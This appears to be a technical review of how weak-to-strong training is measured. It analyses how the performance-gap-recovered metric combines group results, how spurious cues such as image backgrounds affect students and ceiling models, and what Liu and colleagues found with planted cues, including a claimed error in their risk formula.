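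Seo and Han also found that much of the apparent benefit of special training could be achieved without it. They multiplied an ordinary CelebA model's score for each class by a suitable constant, so that the model chose the rarer class more readily. This raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%. They describe the loss in average accuracy as slight, but their results don't give its size at that setting because they tuned the constants separately for each measure.

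Putting too much weight on the weakest cases can also reduce accuracy. *WAT* (2023) studies image classifiers under deliberate attack and measures accuracy by class instead of by group. Tripling the weight on one class raised worst-class accuracy by 23.1% and lowered average accuracy by 0.09%, but increasing the weight further lowered both.

Studies that use balanced accuracy tend to find that it rises with worst-group accuracy instead of trading off against it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that the two rose together across more than 10,000 models, and Pan and colleagues found that optimizing for either led to similar choices of training data. Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because with four groups the worst one counts for a quarter of balanced accuracy. In average accuracy on the Waterbirds training mix, by contrast, waterbirds on land count for 1.2%. The agreement is therefore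 weak evidence that protecting a rare group doesn't lower average accuracy on the natural mix.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. In medical diagnosis, such a model might detect more cases of a disease but also wrongly diagnose more healthy people.

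## How group results combine into one recovered gap

A PGR calculated from average accuracies is a weighted mean of the groups' PGRs. The weights determine how much a failure on conflict cases can lower the overall PGR, and they are not the same as the groups' shares of the test mix.

### How much each group counts

Write w_g, s_g and c_g for the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on group g, and p_g for the group's share of the test mix. The overall gap between supervisor and ceiling is then

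G = Σ p_g (c_g − w_g)

and the overall PGR is

PGR = Σ p_g (s_g − w_g) / G.

Each group also has its own PGR, r_g = (s_g − w_g) / (c_g − w_g), so the student's gain on the group equals r_g (c_g − w_g). Putting that into the formula for the overall PGR gives

PGR = Σ v_g r_g, where v_g = p_g (c_g − w_g) / G.

The weights v_g add up to 1 because G is the sum of their numerators. Each group's weight is its share of the overall gap. A group with 5% of the cases has a weight of 5% only if its gap equals the overall gap. If its gap is larger, its weight is too. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) apply the same group-level formula, which they call the benefit ratio, to semi-supervised learning, where a model trains partly on labels it has produced itself.

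The derivation works for any score that is an average over individual cases, including the error rate and the excess risk (error beyond what label noise makes unavoidable) that Dong and colleagues use. It fails for AUC, because AUC compares pairs of cases, which can belong to different groups. It also applies to only one dataset at a time, so the median over 22 datasets that Burns and colleagues report can't be split up this way.

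Liu and colleagues report the student's accuracy gain over its supervisor instead of a PGR. That gain is Σ p_g (s_g − w_g), which weights each group's gain by its share of the test mix and doesn't use a ceiling accuracy.

### Groups where the supervisor beats the ceiling

If the supervisor and the ceiling model do equally well on a group, the group's PGR is undefined, but the group still contributes p_g (s_g − w_g) / G to the overall PGR.

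A group's weight is negative if the supervisor does better on it than the ceiling model. This could happen when the supervisor learned from data with equally sized groups and the ceiling model learned from skewed data. Liu and colleagues train supervisors and students on this combination of data, but have no ceiling model. Suppose 95% of test cases are majority cases, where the cue is right, and 5% are conflict cases. The supervisor scores 80% on the majority group and 50% on the conflict group, the student 90% and 45%, and the ceiling model 95% and 40%. The majority group's weight is then about 1.04 and the conflict group's is about −0.04.

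Group PGRs are easy to misread here. The student lost five points on the conflict group, but its conflict PGR is +0.5 because its accuracy fell halfway from the supervisor's 50% to the ceiling's 40%. The overall PGR is 0.673, above both the majority PGR of 0.667 and the conflict PGR of 0.5. The overall PGR can fall outside the range of the group PGRs because one of the weights in the sum is negative.

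### Does PGR hide failure on conflict cases?

The argument that it does goes like this. A supervisor's errors concentrate in the conflict groups, and the student copies them. The conflict groups are small, so the overall PGR barely moves. An invented example, which can be called case A, shows that the conclusion is possible:

| Case A | Majority (95%) | Conflict (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
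| Weak supervisor | 80% | 40% | 78.0% |
| Student | 90% | 30% | 87.0% |
| Ceiling model | 92% | 70% | 90.9% |
| Gap | 12 points | 30 points | 12.9 points |
| PGR | 0.83 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Weight | 88% | 12% | |

The student is ten points less accurate than its supervisor on conflict cases, but its PGR is 0.70. If it had matched the ceiling on those cases, its accuracy on them would have been 40 points higher, and its PGR would have risen only to 0.85.

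Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern in real results, where the average improved while one group gained nothing. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, without a weak supervisor. The groups here are defined by puzzle difficulty. Even when the training puzzles were rated at most 800, fine-tuning improved performance on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher the models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

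#### Concentrated errors

There is good evidence that errors concentrate in the worst group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a model normally, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. On four datasets, the worst group's share of these errors was between 2.2 and 15.9 times its share of the training data. The particular examples seemed to matter little, since the second model still reached 86% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the researchers replaced each one with a random example from the same group. These models learned from true labels, as weak supervisors do, so the finding should carry over to supervisors trained on similar data.

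But concentrated errors weaken the conclusion. When a supervisor makes more errors in a group, the ceiling model can beat it by more there, which increases the group's weight. If the ceiling model made no errors, each group's weight would equal its share of the supervisor's errors. A group with 5% of the cases would then have a weight of 11% if it were 2.2 times as common among the errors as in the data, and about 80% if it were 15.9 times as common.

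Case B has a supervisor whose errors are much more concentrated:

| Case B | Majority (95%) | Conflict (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 97% | 40% | 94.15% |
| Student | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Ceiling model | 98% | 90% | 97.6% |
| Gap | 1 point | 50 points | 3.45 points |
| PGR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Weight | 28% | 72% | |

On conflict cases, the student has learned nothing from its supervisor beyond what the supervisor already got right. In this case, the student's low PGR of 0.28 reflects the failure, but its average accuracy of 95.1% does not. The PGR doesn't show which group the failure is in, though, since a student that recovered 28% of the gap in every group would have the same PGR.

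Burns and colleagues created an even more extreme kind of supervision by taking true labels and flipping those of the longest examples until the error rate matched that of a real weak model. A supervisor that made such errors on the test set would be right about every shorter example, so no ceiling model could beat it on those. The long examples would then have 100% of the weight, or more if the ceiling model made errors on the shorter ones, so a student that failed on the long examples could not have a high PGR.

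#### Copied errors

Copying alone also lowers PGR, because a student that copies every error has a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues tested this by including the supervisor's answer in a sentence added to each question, so the student could copy it effortlessly. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

The argument therefore holds only if students correct most of the supervisor's ordinary errors but keep its errors on conflict cases. Another experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They represented science questions from SciQ as numerical features taken from a language model, and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. Students hardly improved on these supervisors. When the researchers instead produced equally inaccurate labels by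 flipping true labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels.

A further experiment combined random and learnable errors by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. Students trained on these labels came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. They had removed the random errors and kept the learnable ones. A supervisor that follows the background of a photograph also makes learnable errors, so a student could keep those too. The evidence is limited to one dataset and very simple classifiers, and the learnable errors had no known connection to a spurious cue.

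The student in Case A did worse on conflict cases than if it had only copied its supervisor. Copying would have given it 40% on those cases, for a conflict PGR of 0, but it scored 30%, so it also got wrong some cases that the supervisor got right. The overall PGR differs little, at 0.70 compared with 0.74 for copying.

#### Small groups

Conflict groups are usually small in the training data, but the weights depend on the test mix, which researchers choose. The three models of case A give very different results as the share of conflict cases in the test changes:

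| Conflict share of test mix | Weight of conflict group | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 38% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.00 |

On the 50/50 mix, the supervisor and student both average 60%, so PGR is 0. The student's ten-point gain on one half of the cases cancels its ten-point loss on the other.

Papers use both kinds of mix. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group by its size in the training data, and notes that the resulting average gives less insight into differences between groups. Liu and colleagues use test sets with equal groups. Half of the Waterbirds test images are conflict cases. If the models of case A had these accuracies on Waterbirds, the plain average over the test images would give a PGR of 0, while reweighting the groups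 to match the training data would give 0.70.

The choice of group weights matters just as much for real models. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a model trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 98.1% when groups are weighted by their share of the training data and 88.1% when they are weighted equally. On CelebA, the averages are 95.3% and 81.2%. A PGR is calculated from three such averages, and changing the weights can shift each by a different amount.

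### When a high PGR misleads

Whether the overall PGR barely moves depends on how the conflict gap compares with the majority gap. Let p be the conflict group's share of the test mix and k the conflict gap divided by the majority gap. The conflict group's weight is then

v = pk / (1 − p + pk).

If the student does no better than the ceiling model on majority cases, the majority PGR is at most 1. The overall PGR is then at most (1 − v) + v × conflict PGR, which rearranges to

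conflict PGR ≥ 1 − (1 − PGR) / v.

This lower bound shows how much we can infer about the conflict group from a good overall result. The table applies it to an overall PGR of 0.8 and a conflict share of 5%. Burns and colleagues reached a median PGR of about 0.8 with their best method on language tasks.

| Conflict gap ÷ majority gap | Weight of conflict group | Lowest possible conflict PGR |
|---|---|---|
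| 1 | 5% | −3.00 |
| 2.5 (case A) | 12% | −0.72 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.04 |
| 19 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 50 (case B) | 72% | 0.72 |

A student with an overall PGR of 0.8 can still do very badly on conflict cases if the gaps are equal. If the gaps are like those in case B, the student must have recovered at least 72% of the conflict gap to reach the same PGR.

A high PGR can therefore hide failure when conflict cases are rare in the test mix, the supervisor makes many errors on ordinary cases, and the student corrects most of those errors. The supervisor in case A meets the second condition because it gets 20% of ordinary cases wrong. PGR works best when the supervisor's only serious weakness is its reliance on the spurious cue, even though such a supervisor looks like the clearest example of the problem.

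The overall PGR depends least on a small group when the supervisor is far below the ceiling model. No group's gap can exceed 100 points, so a group's weight can't exceed its share of the test mix divided by the overall gap. Suppose a supervisor averages 65% and the ceiling model 95%, a gap of 30 points. A conflict group with 5% of the cases could then have a weight of at most 17%, and only if the supervisor got all of those cases wrong and the ceiling model got them all right. This is a problem for weak-to-strong experiments because supervisors far below the ceiling best represent people overseeing much more capable systems.

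The same arithmetic applies inside a group. The conflict PGR for Waterbirds is a weighted mean over two kinds of conflict image, and the PGR for each kind is a weighted mean over species. The student can therefore fail on one species even when the conflict PGR is good. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changes the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group and finds that most existing methods lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

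### A ceiling that relies on the cue

The discussion so far assumes that the ceiling model is a sound reference. Burns and colleagues intend its score to reflect "everything the strong model knows". But a model trained on true labels can still rely on a spurious cue. Besides their results on Waterbirds and CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on true labels for sentence pairs gave 82.5% accuracy on average but only 65.7% on the worst group. A ceiling model trained the same way would have the same weakness.

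Case C shows what this does to PGR:

| Case C | Majority (95%) | Conflict (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 85% | 35% | 82.5% |
| Student | 94% | 45% | 91.55% |
| Ceiling model | 95% | 45% | 92.5% |
| PGR | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Splitting PGR by group makes the result look even better here, and only the conflict accuracy itself shows the failure. The conflict PGR is 1.0, although the student gets 55% of conflict cases wrong, which is worse than random guessing on a task with two possible answers.

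Now suppose a better way of training on true labels gives the strong model 85% accuracy on conflict cases and leaves its majority accuracy unchanged. The student's conflict PGR falls from 1.0 to 0.2, but the overall PGR falls only to 0.75, because the conflict group's weight is still only 21%. If the better ceiling model also lost two points on majority cases, the overall PGR would be 0.90, almost the same as with the flawed ceiling. Fixing the ceiling therefore makes the conflict PGR much more informative but may not improve the overall PGR as a measure.

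#### Can a better ceiling be trained?

Retraining only a model's last layer, which turns its internal representations into an answer, can often raise worst-group accuracy with little compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined models that had learned to rely on the background of Waterbirds images. These models still represented the features of the birds almost as well as models trained on data without the spurious correlation, and retraining their last layer greatly improved worst-group accuracy. On Dominoes, an artificial dataset that joins an easily recognized image to a harder one, some models scored 0% on the worst group even though a simple classifier could predict the correct answer from their internal representations.

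*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that most of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training came from how the last layer weighted the features rather than from better features. After last-layer retraining, models from both kinds of training performed about equally well.

Burns and colleagues saw a related effect in weak-to-strong training. On a subset of their language tasks, a simple classifier trained with true labels on the strong model's internal activations averaged 72% accuracy. The average rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels before training the classifier. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers, so these students represented the task better than their answers suggested. The tasks had no planted cue, so this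 is weaker evidence about conflict cases than the Waterbirds results.

A repaired ceiling can still be too low. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining, which they also tested on realistic medical data, can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. If the 85% in case C came from such a model, the strong model might be capable of more, and even a conflict PGR of 0.2 would then be too high.

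#### What each ceiling measures

The repaired ceiling is arguably unfair to the student when measuring how much accuracy was lost by replacing true labels with pseudolabels. Last-layer retraining uses a small set of true labels in which every group is equally common, and the student had no such set. The ordinary ceiling is the right one for this measurement. In case C, the student lost no accuracy on conflict cases, because training on the same skewed data with true labels would also have produced 45%.

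Weak-to-strong research usually asks how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision can bring out. The repaired ceiling fits that question better, and measured against it, the student in case C has recovered only a fifth of what was available on conflict cases. Comparing PGR under the two ceilings also helps identify why recovery is low. If conflict PGR is low against both ceilings, the likely cause is the pseudolabels or how the student learned from them. If it is high against the ordinary ceiling but low against the repaired one, the likely cause is the skewed data.

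### Two meanings of "worst-group PGR"

An obvious way to combine PGR with worst-group accuracy is to report a worst-group PGR, but the term can mean two things. One is the PGR calculated from the three models' worst-group accuracies. The other is the lowest of the group PGRs. They can differ even in sign:

| | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 40% | 60% | 40% |
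| Student | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Ceiling model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| PGR | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 from the accuracies above |

The worst-group accuracies are 40% for the supervisor, 50% for the student and 80% for the strong ceiling, which gives a PGR of (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. This figure compares accuracies on different images, because the supervisor does worst on waterbirds on land and the student does worst on landbirds on water. Worst-group PGR could also mean the lowest PGR of any group, which is −0.5, or the PGR on the group where the supervisor does worst, which is 0.5. Gains in worst-group accuracy, like those that Liu and colleagues report, can also mix groups. Here the gain is ten points, although the student is ten points less accurate than the supervisor on landbirds on water.

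Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy a model can have on any mix of these groups, so the ratio of worst-group accuracies is a sensible measure of how far the student raised that minimum toward the ceiling's. Here the student raised it from 40% to 50%, a quarter of the way to the ceiling's 80%. But the ratio is not an average of the group PGRs and can be higher than all of them. Suppose the supervisor scores 40% and 60% on two groups, the student 60% and 61%, and the ceiling model 90% and 62%. The student has recovered 40% of the gap on the first group and 50% on the second, but the ratio is (60 − 40) / (62 − 40), or about 91%.

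The lowest group PGR shows whether the student fell behind its supervisor in any group, as long as the ceiling model beats the supervisor in every group. But it does not show how large the loss was. In case B, the majority gap was one point, so a student that scored 96.5% on majority cases, compared with the supervisor's 97%, would have a majority PGR of −0.5. Landbirds on water have the same PGR in the table above, but there the student lost ten points rather than half a point.

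## Weak-to-strong experiments with planted spurious cues

The direct evidence on spurious cues in weak-to-strong training comes from Liu and colleagues, who planted such cues in image data. They measured students' average accuracy on all four of their datasets and worst-group accuracy on the three with well-defined groups. Most changes they tested moved both measures in the same direction, but often by different amounts. On Waterbirds, how much better one training method looks than another therefore depends on which measure is used.

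### Five models, four datasets and two conflict shares

Liu and colleagues used five pretrained vision models: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. They trained only the last layer of each model, so a student could learn to weigh its existing features differently but couldn't learn new ones.

Five models make ten pairings. In each pairing, the model that was less accurate on the dataset supervised the other, so the roles could change from one dataset to another. For example, CLIP supervised DINOv2 on Waterbirds, but DINOv2 supervised CLIP on photographs of faces, even though this version of DINOv2 is the larger model. "Weak" here means less accurate at the task, whereas the original idea was that a small model would supervise a much larger one.

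The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious cue | Conflict share of skewed training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% | 1,804 |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% | 792 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 810 |

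In the skewed BFFHQ training set, 99.5% of the faces belong to young women or old men. Liu and colleagues built BG-COCO by combining cats and dogs from one image collection with living rooms, dining rooms and parks from another. Cats usually appear indoors and dogs in parks.

Each dataset also has a balanced training set, in which the cue doesn't predict the label. The researchers drew from both the skewed and balanced sets so they could control the conflict share separately in the supervisor's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data. This matters in practice because a developer often has to accept the supervisor as it is but can choose which unlabeled data to collect. When the researchers changed the conflict share of the unlabeled data, they kept the number of images constant, so the results don't reflect more training data.

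ImageNet-9 fits this scheme less well. Its skewed version puts each object on a background from another image of the same class, while its balanced version uses random backgrounds. Liu and colleagues assign the random version a conflict share of 50% because its backgrounds are uninformative, as they are at 50% in the two-class datasets. But if all nine classes supply backgrounds equally often, the literal share is about eight in nine, because that fraction of backgrounds comes from the wrong class.

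ImageNet-9 also has no well-defined groups, so it has no worst-group accuracy. Crossing its nine kinds of object with nine kinds of background would give 81 groups, with about ten test images each. The ImageNet-9 results don't show failures on particular combinations of object and background.

### An average that already favors conflict cases

All the test sets are balanced, so the average accuracy Liu and colleagues report on the three datasets with groups is balanced accuracy. The worst group has a quarter of the weight in that average.

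As in case A, an average over equal groups can reveal a failure on conflict cases that an average over the natural mix would hide.

The agreement between the two measures in this study shows that balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy tend to move together. It is therefore much weaker evidence about the average accuracy used to compute a typical PGR, which usually comes from a test set where conflict cases are rare.

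Because the study has no ceiling model, a gain of five points over the supervisor could be nearly all the improvement the strong model was capable of, or only a small part of it. Readers therefore can't calculate PGR from the published results, either for the whole test set or for any group.

### When more conflict images help

In the first experiment, the supervisors learned from balanced data, in which the cue did not predict the label. Liu and colleagues then raised the conflict share of the student's unlabeled data from zero to the highest each dataset allowed, which was 50% for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 40% for ImageNet-9 and 23% for BFFHQ. In the second experiment, the supervisors learned from skewed data, and Liu and colleagues raised the conflict share of the unlabeled data from the skewed value to 50%.

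The student's gain mostly rose in the first experiment and fell in the second:

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: gain rose (average) | Balanced supervisor: gain rose (worst group) | Skewed supervisor: gain fell (average) | Skewed supervisor: gain fell (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
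| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 | — | 9 of 10 | — |

The supervisor stays the same while the unlabeled data changes, so any change in the gain equals the change in the student's accuracy. A falling gain means that the student did worse than it would have with other unlabeled data, not necessarily that it did worse than its supervisor.

With a skewed supervisor, collecting more conflict images lowered the student's worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30 pairings. This second result surprised the researchers. It probably occurs because the supervisor labels conflict images badly. Suppose it labels 95% of majority images correctly but only 50% of conflict images. If conflict images make up 5% of the data, about 7% of its pseudolabels are wrong. If they make up 50%, more than 27% are wrong, and most of the wrong labels follow the background. A balanced supervisor labels conflict images more accurately, so adding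 more of them gives the student useful examples.

#### How closely the measures agree

Across the three datasets with groups, the totals are almost identical for average and worst-group accuracy. With balanced supervisors, the gain rose in 29 of 30 pairings on each measure. With skewed supervisors, it fell in 23 pairings on average accuracy and 22 on worst-group accuracy. A researcher using either measure alone would have drawn the same general conclusion about which unlabeled data to use.

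The two measures can give equal totals and still disagree about individual pairings. With balanced supervisors, they disagree on exactly two pairings, one on BFFHQ and one on BG-COCO. With skewed supervisors, the counts show only that they disagree on at least three and at most fifteen of the thirty pairings. On Waterbirds, for example, the three pairings that break the pattern on average accuracy may or may not include the two that break it on worst-group accuracy.

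The counts also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each of the five models appears in four of the ten pairings, and one unusual model can affect all four results.

The changes differ more in size than in direction. Liu and colleagues plot the gain averaged over all pairings. Judging by the scales of these plots, it varied over roughly ten points for average accuracy and fifteen for worst-group accuracy. When both kinds of data had the same skewed conflict share, the average gain was positive on all four datasets, though some students may still have fallen behind their supervisors.

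### Retraining on confident answers

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to help students when the two conflict shares differ. They train the student on all the pseudolabels as usual, then train it again on the supervisor's labels for the images on which the student is most confident. The method doesn't require group labels.

The second round of training uses a different loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the student gives probability P to the pseudolabel, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero. The replacement, called generalized cross-entropy, is

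(1 − P^q) / q,

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values limit the penalty for rejecting a pseudolabel. When P falls from 50% to 1%, for example, the ordinary loss becomes 6.6 times as large, while with q = 0.7 it becomes only 2.5 times as large. A student that is sure a pseudolabel is wrong is therefore under less pressure to accept it.

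#### A confident subset with few conflict images

With a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabeled data, the highest-confidence images come almost entirely from the majority groups, so selecting them undoes the balance of the unlabeled data. The supervisor and the student both label nearly all of these images correctly, and worst-group accuracy rises despite the imbalance.

The size of the subset limits how skewed the selection can be. The researchers tried subsets of 20%, 40% and 60% of the images in this setting. Half of all the images are conflict cases, so at least one-sixth of the 60% subset must be conflict cases. Only the smaller subsets can consist almost entirely of majority images.

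Liu and colleagues explain the improvement mainly by the conflict shares. Their theory predicts that a student gains most when the conflict share of the unlabeled data is close to the supervisor's, and the selection moves it closer. A simpler explanation is that the selection removes wrong labels. The student can fit the label of a waterbird on water by using either the bird or the background, and its pretraining may lead it to use the bird. Training on a waterbird on land labeled "landbird" pushes it to use the background instead.

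The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the images with wrong pseudolabels are mostly conflict images. Researchers could test them by removing only the mislabeled conflict images. The remaining, correctly labeled conflict images should hurt the student if the share of conflict images itself matters, but help it if the wrong labels are the problem.

*Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. This raises worst-group accuracy by increasing the influence of conflict images, which have true labels in that setting. The same images can do harm when their pseudolabels come from a skewed supervisor, which suggests that the labels are the source of the harm.

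#### Which part of the method matters

Liu and colleagues tested the method without each of its two parts. With a skewed supervisor and balanced unlabeled data, selecting confident images mattered more than the new loss:

| Dataset | Benefit of selection: average | Benefit of selection: worst group | Benefit of new loss: average | Benefit of new loss: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.8 points | 8.6 points | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
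| BFFHQ | 2.7 points | 3.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 points |
| BG-COCO | 3.4 points | 5.4 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| ImageNet-9 | 5.1 points | — | 0.5 points | — |

Selection and the new loss both raised worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy. The same was true in the opposite setting, with a balanced supervisor and skewed unlabeled data, except that selection on BFFHQ raised both measures about equally. In that setting, the new loss added three to five points on the datasets with groups, about as much as selection did.

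### How large the improvement looks

The complete method improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training in both settings, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure:

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabeled data: average | Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabeled data: worst group | Skewed supervisor, balanced unlabeled data: average | Skewed supervisor, balanced unlabeled data: worst group |
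|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.32% | 10.12% | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | 5.52% | 4.06% | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | 10.51% | 11.76% | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.23% | — | 11.23% | — |

With a skewed supervisor, the average improvement is 7.72% on Waterbirds and 4.50% on BG-COCO. The worst-group improvement is four times the average on Waterbirds but slightly below the average on BG-COCO, a difference readers would not expect from the averages alone.

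Liu and colleagues also report a worst-group improvement of 21.14% on Waterbirds for the two settings combined. This is the average of 10.12% in one setting and 32.15% in the other, so it doesn't describe either well.

#### Percentages of different baselines

These percentages are relative to the ordinary student's accuracy, which makes the two measures harder to compare. Suppose that student scores 80% on average and 50% on its worst group. A 7.72% improvement in average accuracy is then 6.2 points, and a 32.15% improvement in worst-group accuracy is 16.1 points. The worst-group gain is still larger, but it is 2.6 times the average gain when measured in points, compared with about four times when measured in relative terms.

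The same correction makes the BG-COCO result look less favorable to the worst group. With the same baselines, the 4.50% gain in average accuracy is 3.6 points, while the 3.71% gain in worst-group accuracy is 1.9 points. Most of the improvement would then have gone to groups that were already doing better. These baselines are only illustrative. The published figures are averages over pairings, so a few students with very low worst-group accuracy could account for much of the 32%.

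The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of pairing, dataset and setting. The three exceptions all had a skewed supervisor and involved MAE, and the largest was a loss of 3.52% on BG-COCO. Liu and colleagues give no such count for worst-group accuracy, so we can't tell how often the method lowered it.

#### A comparison that depends on the measure

The clearest effect of the choice of measure comes from a comparison with an earlier method. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tested the training objective that had helped GPT-4 recover nearly 80% of the gap, which lets a student keep confident answers that contradict its supervisor. They report how much more their own method improved accuracy. Subtracting these differences from the results above gives the improvement from the earlier objective:

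| Waterbirds setting | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabeled data | Retraining on confident answers | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Balanced supervisor, skewed unlabeled data | Earlier objective | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Skewed supervisor, balanced unlabeled data | Retraining on confident answers | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| Skewed supervisor, balanced unlabeled data | Earlier objective | 1.8% | 28.7% |

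With a skewed supervisor, the new method improves average accuracy more than four times as much as the earlier method does, but its improvement in worst-group accuracy is only 12% larger. The earlier method therefore achieves most of the new one's worst-group improvement, although the averages alone might suggest that it does little against a spurious cue.

The earlier objective may have raised accuracy on the worst group while lowering it on others. With the illustrative baselines of 80% and 50%, it would add about 14 points to the worst group. That alone would raise the average over four equal groups by 3.6 points, but the average rose by only about 1.5. The true baselines could change this conclusion, and confirming it would require the accuracy of each group.

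### What the theory predicts for each group

Liu and colleagues also derive formulas for the errors of the supervisor and the student. In their analysis, the task is to predict a number, and error is measured by excess risk, the squared error beyond what label noise makes unavoidable. Each case has core features, such as a bird's shape, that determine the answer, and group features, such as the background, whose average differs between majority and conflict cases. Both models can represent the core features fully, but they mix them with group features, the supervisor more heavily than the student.

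The formulas use three conflict shares: ℓ in the supervisor's labeled data, u in the student's unlabeled data and t in the test mix. Two further quantities describe the supervisor. F measures how many dimensions its representation uses for each core feature, and D is the squared distance between the two groups in its features, divided by the variance within a group. The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and unlabeled data is plentiful. Apart from a factor that both share, the published risks are then

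supervisor: F + (t − ℓ)² D

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² D.

Setting t to 0 gives the risk on majority cases, and setting it to 1 gives the risk on conflict cases. Liu and colleagues use t = 0.5 for the average and treat t = 1 as the counterpart of worst-group accuracy. In the experiments, however, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four group accuracies, and the group with the lowest accuracy may not be a conflict group.

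The model also leaves out an important source of error: a group feature can predict the label in the supervisor's training data, as the background does in Waterbirds. The model's group features don't help predict the answer, so a supervisor with unlimited labeled data would make no systematic errors, however skewed the data was. All of its errors come from training on a limited number of noisy labels.

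#### Equally bad on both groups

The student's formula doesn't contain t, so the student's risk is the same on both groups however skewed the supervisor is. The group risk disparity, which Liu and colleagues define as the difference between the two risks, is therefore zero.

A student can have zero disparity and still do badly. Suppose the supervisor's data had a conflict share of 5%, with F = 2 and D = 20. If the student's unlabeled data has the same share, the student's risk is 1 on both groups. If that data is balanced instead, the risk is 5.05 on both groups.

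According to the published formulas, the supervisor's risk would be 2.05 on majority cases and 20.05 on conflict cases. The student with balanced data would therefore do much better than its supervisor on conflict cases but much worse on majority cases, which is part of why its risk would be equal across the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased supervisor can still harm a student whose disparity is zero.

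### An error in the average-risk formula

The published formulas can't be right for a mixture of two groups, because the average risk on a mixture is the weighted mean of the group risks, (1 − t) × majority risk + t × conflict risk. That mean is linear in t, but the supervisor's published risk depends on the square of t − ℓ.

The problem affects the main example of failure in the paper, which has ℓ = 0.4 and u = 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student does worse than its supervisor on average if D is greater than 12.5 × (F − 1). With F = 2 and D = 20, their formulas give these risks:

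| Published formulas | Majority | Conflict | Average by formula | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 5.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Student | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The student has the lower risk on both groups, but the formula for the average gives it the higher average risk. A weighted average of 5.2 and 9.2 must lie between those two values, so it cannot be 2.2.

The error seems to come from a matrix that records the average products of the group features. In a mixture with conflict share η, a fraction η of the cases is shifted by the full distance between the groups, so the shift should enter this matrix in proportion to η. The published matrix has η² instead, which would be correct for a single population in which every case was shifted by a fraction η of the distance. The squared share appears in the matrices for both models and remains in the version published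 at ICLR 2026. The paper reports that simulations match its formulas. This could happen if the simulated data also came from a single shifted population, but the paper doesn't explain how the simulation drew its groups.

#### What changes after the correction

Replacing η² with η and leaving the rest of the derivation unchanged gives different formulas. Write E for D / (1 + ℓ(1 − ℓ)D). If the student's own features don't distinguish the groups at all, the risks become

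supervisor: F + (1 − 2ℓ)(t − ℓ) E

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² E.

The supervisor's risk now changes in a straight line with t, as it should. In the example of failure, the results are:

| Corrected formulas | Majority | Conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.72 | 2.41 | 2.07 |
| Student | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The student now does better on both groups and on average, so the example no longer shows a failure. In this simple case, the student's average risk is never higher than the supervisor's when the conflict shares are at most 50%. The paper's central prediction still holds here, because the student's risk grows with the square of the difference between u and ℓ.

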